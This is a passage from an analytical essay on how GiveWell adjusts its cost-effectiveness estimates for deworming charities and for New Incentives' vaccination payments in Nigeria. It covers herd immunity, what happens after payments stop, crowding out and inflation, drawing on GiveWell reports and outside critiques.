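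GiveWell replied that it mostly avoids the problem by adjusting inputs sceptically before they go into the model. Since most inputs already reflect what it believes after weighing the evidence, a further penalty on the result would move the estimate away from those beliefs and count too heavily against uncertain programmes such as deworming. GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments bring estimates closer to the truth, because it never observes the true values.

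This reply makes the weightings harder to justify. If −35% was GiveWell's considered belief about outside deworming, cutting it to −14% was the kind of extra correction that GiveWell rejects. If −35% was only a first impression, it did need adjusting, but towards a plausible value. The optimizer's curse makes the choice more important for harms, since programmes whose harms GiveWell understates are more likely to clear its funding bar.

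In the same document, GiveWell describes a better way to handle an uncertain harm. It had been reducing the estimated effect of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad because of insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The tests behind these figures were so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. As one remedy, GiveWell suggested moving each country's figure towards the regional average. Moving the figures towards zero would have meant assuming that resistance is probably absent, in a region where GiveWell had good reason to think it was common.

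### What deworming would have happened anyway?

In August 2022, before Joshi's criticism appeared, GiveWell removed its four deworming charities from its list of top charities because their outcomes were too uncertain, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. GiveWell kept making deworming grants and faced the same question in more difficult forms.

A single deduction for all locations does not account for differences in how common deworming is outside the programme. Deworm the World told GiveWell that such deworming was more common in Lagos, which is more urban than the other Nigerian states in the programme. In 2024 GiveWell decided not to renew its funding for Lagos beyond 2025, because it estimated that worm infections there were lighter and costs were relatively high.

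In India, Deworm the World helps state governments run their own deworming days. According to government figures, the share of children treated in five states rose from about 55% to 80% in the three years after it began helping. If its help caused the whole increase, the grants were about 25 times as good as the benchmark. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) adjusts for conflicting data and for progress the states would have made anyway, and gives a best guess of 8 times, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 2 to 16.

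The core model also assumes that without further treatment, worms would be as common as they were before the programme began. In Kenya, infection with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% of children in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, and GiveWell doubts that it would return to its earlier level. It therefore considers its April 2023 estimate for Kenya, about 35 times cash, too high, but doesn't know by how much. Rather than guess at a percentage discount, GiveWell stopped basing its decisions on the model in places where worms had become much rarer.

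In May 2025 GiveWell decided to reduce its support for deworming over time. It gave Deworm the World a final year of funding for Kenya and for Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in Pakistan, and continued to support four Nigerian states. GiveWell had earlier estimated that the Nigerian programme was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It did not update that analysis, but expected the programme to remain cost-effective because worms were still moderately common there.

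## Vaccination payments: checking rough guesses against later work

New Incentives works in northern Nigeria, where government clinics vaccinate infants for free but many parents don't bring them. The charity's field officers check which children qualify and pay their caregivers 1,000 naira at each of six visits, about $5 in total. In September 2024 it was planning a 5,000 naira bonus for children who finish the schedule. According to New Incentives' *Cash transfers that save lives*, the charity has enrolled about 7.5 million infants.

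GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2024) uses the state of Bauchi as its worked example. Enrolling a child there costs about $18, and GiveWell assumes that 82% of enrolled children would get their vaccines anyway. A $1 million grant therefore leads to about 9,900 extra vaccinated children. Without vaccines, 6.1% of them would die of vaccine-preventable diseases before age five. Vaccination cuts that risk by 53%, so averting a death costs about $3,100. Adding deaths averted at older ages, later income and the payments themselves brings the core model's estimate to about 17 times cash. GiveWell then adds 50% for effects the core model omits. After deductions for delivery and other funders' responses, the result is 21 times cash.

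Part of that 50% is for people who never got a vaccine from the programme but are less likely to catch a disease because other people did.

### Protecting people without vaccinating them

GiveWell's core model is static, meaning that it multiplies the number of extra vaccinated children by a fixed risk of death. In a dynamic model, the risk falls as more people become immune, because each infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease. The benefit to others then depends on how many people are already immune.

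Each case of a hypothetical disease would infect ten other people if nobody were immune. In the simplest textbook model, about 10% of each generation ends up neither vaccinated nor infected, as long as the disease keeps circulating. If vaccines make half of a generation immune, another 40% catch the disease, which is 80% of those without vaccine protection. Immunising 100 more children then prevents 100 infections in the long run, 80 among those children and 20 among other people, so the benefit to others is 25% of the direct benefit.

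| Immune through vaccination | Share of the rest who catch the disease | Benefit to others, relative to direct benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 70% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 100% |

The disease dies out at 90%, the herd immunity threshold, though the table shows that other people benefit well before a community reaches it. A realistic model would need separate calculations for each disease and data on who mixes with whom and how long immunity lasts. GiveWell staff explained in *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2021) that they had not tried this because it would add "a substantial degree of complexity".

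They used supplemental adjustments instead. The 2022 list for New Incentives had 16 entries, and the table gives the six that matter most here.

| Effect | Rough best guess | Weighting | Percentage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd immunity | +25% | 50% | +12.5% |
| Lower likelihood of infecting others | +10% | 60% | +6% |
| Effects during outbreaks | +10% | 40% | +4% |
| Untargeted strains replacing targeted ones | −10% | 40% | −4% |
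| Inflation | −10% | 50% | −5% |
| Crowding out of New Incentives | −25% | 70% | −17.5% |
| Ten other entries | +35% | | +22.8% |
| Total | +35% | | +18.8% |

The top two entries are hard to separate because herd immunity results from vaccinated people infecting fewer others. GiveWell may have meant one to cover the ordinary benefit of reduced transmission and the other to cover the chance of reaching herd immunity.

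The evidence that any community was near the threshold was weak. GiveWell pointed to vaccination rates close to 80% in the areas where New Incentives worked during its randomised trial, but those rates came from parents' reports. When GiveWell checked the reports against the scars left by the tuberculosis vaccine, it concluded the true rate for that vaccine was about 69%. It also thought the measles vaccine worked only about 69% of the time in Nigeria. If measles vaccination was as common as tuberculosis vaccination, fewer than half of the children were immune to measles through vaccination.

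### Checking the 20%

Naik and Field (2022), in *A critique of GiveWell’s CEA model for Conditional Cash Transfers for vaccination*, an entry in the same contest as Joshi's, argued that GiveWell was counting too little herd immunity. They called dynamic models the "gold standard" for vaccines, and objected to weighting the 25% guess down because the effect was hard to model or because other cost-effectiveness analyses left it out. Herd immunity is irrelevant to most of the programmes GiveWell compares, so its absence from their models is no evidence of how much it matters for vaccines.

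They suggested using a figure from a review of vaccine studies in low- and middle-income countries. Including herd immunity lowered the cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) by 28% on average. In studies that used disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the cost fell by 61%. Even under GiveWell's scoring system, they would have given the effect at least 8 points out of 9. Taking 80% of the 28% reduction gives 22.4%, compared with the 12.5% that GiveWell used.

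That calculation understates their case. If the cost of a unit of health falls by 28%, each dollar buys 39% more health (1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39), and if it falls by 61%, each dollar buys 156% more. But some of the fall may come from savings on treatment, which GiveWell counts separately. Naik and Field also doubted that the communities in the programme were close to herd immunity, and recommended modelling one scenario in which they reach it and one in which they don't.

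GiveWell took up the criticism in its 2023 review of its top charities. It described its allowance for transmission as "a simple 20% upward adjustment" and called relying on it "ad hoc". The 20% was the rounded sum of the two 2022 entries, 12.5% and 6%. The reviewers weren't sure that more work would change the result, but they planned to ask epidemiologists and disease modellers.

Before those conversations, staff thought there was a moderately high chance that the benefits were 40% to 100% higher than they had estimated. GiveWell's wording leaves it unclear whether this meant all the benefits of vaccination or only the benefits to other people. If it meant all of them, the estimate for Bauchi could have been 29 to 42 times cash instead of 21.

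After speaking to several modellers and doing some light desk research, GiveWell reported in December 2025 that protecting other people probably adds roughly 10% to 25% to the number of deaths that vaccination averts directly. This range combines a model of the effect on unvaccinated children under five with rough adjustments for everyone else.

The old 20% is within the new range of 10% to 25%, while the unweighted guesses add up to 35%, which is above it. The comparison isn't exact, because GiveWell applied the 20% to the whole core result and the new range applies only to deaths. Deaths averted make up 75% of the core benefits in Bauchi, so if nothing else changed, the new range would be about 8% to 19% of the core result there. The old figure may therefore have been slightly too high, and replacing it would lower the estimate for Bauchi by 8% at most.

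GiveWell calls the new range a first pass and found the most conflicting evidence on the measles and pneumococcal vaccines. This uncertainty matters because the largest share of the benefit in GiveWell's 2021 model came from preventing lung infections, which is one of the pneumococcal vaccine's main effects.

The textbook model may partly explain why the evidence conflicts. Vaccination rates where New Incentives works are about 40% to 70%. At those rates, with a vaccine that works 69% of the time, the benefit to others is 16% to 24% for the invented disease, where each case would infect ten people. If each case would infect four people instead, the benefit is roughly 50% to 95%. So the range that worried staff and the one they settled on are both possible, depending on the disease, and a single percentage for all the vaccines probably hides large differences.

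In December 2025 GiveWell was still planning to add explicit transmission effects to its published cost-effectiveness analysis. It rated its progress on factors its models may miss at 4 out of 10. It had not looked into whether preventing malaria, or the diseases that vitamin A protects against, also reduces transmission, so improving the vaccine model alone could make its comparisons between programmes less consistent.

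### When the payments stop

The 2022 list does not cover what happens after New Incentives leaves an area. Parents who are used to being paid may see less reason to bring their next child without payment, and vaccination rates could fall below what they would have been without the programme. Naik and Field mentioned the problem in 2022, noting that payments don't address parents' own motivation. GiveWell still made no allowance for it in its analysis as of April 2024, and later said it had been a mistake to put off the question.

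By September 2024, GiveWell's best guess was that ending the payments would lower vaccination by 1% to 3% among later children of participating caregivers. For states where the programme doesn't yet operate, GiveWell converted this into a deduction of 11% to 32%. Its December 2025 update gives roughly 10% to 30%.

Such a small fall can matter this much because the programme pays for many vaccinations that would have happened anyway. Suppose that 100 enrolled infants include 18 who would otherwise have gone without vaccines, as in Bauchi. If their caregivers have another 150 children after the payments end, and two fewer in every hundred get vaccinated, that is three vaccinations lost, or a sixth of the original gain. (The 150 is invented.)

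GiveWell applies the deduction only to new states, presumably because entering a state creates the risk, while further funding in an existing state mostly postpones it. If funding in a new state were estimated to be 10 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, the deduction would lower that to between 7 and 9 times, which could be above or below the bar of 8 times that GiveWell was using in November 2025. GiveWell says the change has made it somewhat less likely to support expansion.

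It also describes the adjustment as "highly speculative". There is little good evidence from low- and middle-income countries on ending payments for childhood vaccination, and the programme might instead leave behind better supply chains and a habit of vaccinating. Still, for new states, omitting the effect now looks like a bigger error than any that the work on transmission has revealed.

### What "crowding out" means

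In 2021, GiveWell defined the −25% entry for "crowding out" as the risk that other vaccination efforts would push coverage close to 100%, leaving New Incentives with few children to add. The name can also suggest the problem described above, and Naik and Field seem to have read it that way, since they discussed it as payments replacing parents' own motivation.

The trial had given GiveWell reason to worry because reported vaccination rates in the comparison areas, where New Incentives made no payments, rose from about 15–25% in 2017 to around 60% by the end of it. Clinic records there showed no increase, and GiveWell couldn't explain the difference.

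Crowding out is the other large harm, besides outside deworming, that Joshi wanted GiveWell to model. By Joshi's "extremely crude" estimate, using raw guesses would lower the cost-effectiveness of New Incentives by 8%. SoGive probably got this figure by changing only the crowding-out entry, from −17.5% to −25%. That change lowers cost-effectiveness by about 6%, and later steps in the spreadsheet probably account for the rest. SoGive can't have used the raw guess for every entry, because that would raise the total adjustment from 18.8% to 35% and make the programme look about 14% better. Using raw guesses for all the harms would lower the result by about 23%.

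GiveWell had given the crowding-out entry full marks for ease of modelling, so its absence from the core model is odd. Like the spacing of net campaigns, it changes the main benefit instead of adding a separate one. By 2024 GiveWell was using past trends to project vaccination rates without the programme, and it may have dropped the entry. Starting from the 2022 total of 18.8%, removing crowding out and adding the 14 points GiveWell added for treatment costs in 2023 gives 50.3%, close to the 50% used for Bauchi. Other changes could have produced the same total.

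During the 2023 review, GiveWell staff noticed that vaccination had been rising by 5 percentage points a year in several states before New Incentives arrived, while their model assumed about 1.5 points. They thought they might be overestimating cost-effectiveness by about 10%. GiveWell later analysed surveys from 2013 to 2023 and lowered its assumed decline in the unvaccinated share of children from 5% a year to 2%. Over five years, that leaves about 17% more unvaccinated children for the programme to reach. The change raised estimated cost-effectiveness by 8% to 20%, depending on the state. GiveWell warns that the state-level survey samples are often very small, and plans to revisit the figure as new data arrive.

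Inflation has been just as hard to predict. In 2022, when Nigerian inflation was 21%, Naik and Field argued that GiveWell's −5% adjustment was far too small and that a better one would raise the cost of saving a life by 18%. Yet the cost of enrolling a child fell from about $39 in 2020 to $18 in 2024, partly because the naira lost value against the dollar. That loss can also make a payment of 1,000 naira a weaker incentive. Naik and Field cited a Nigerian study in which increasing the payment 2.6-fold raised the odds ratio for vaccination from 3.4 to 7.6.
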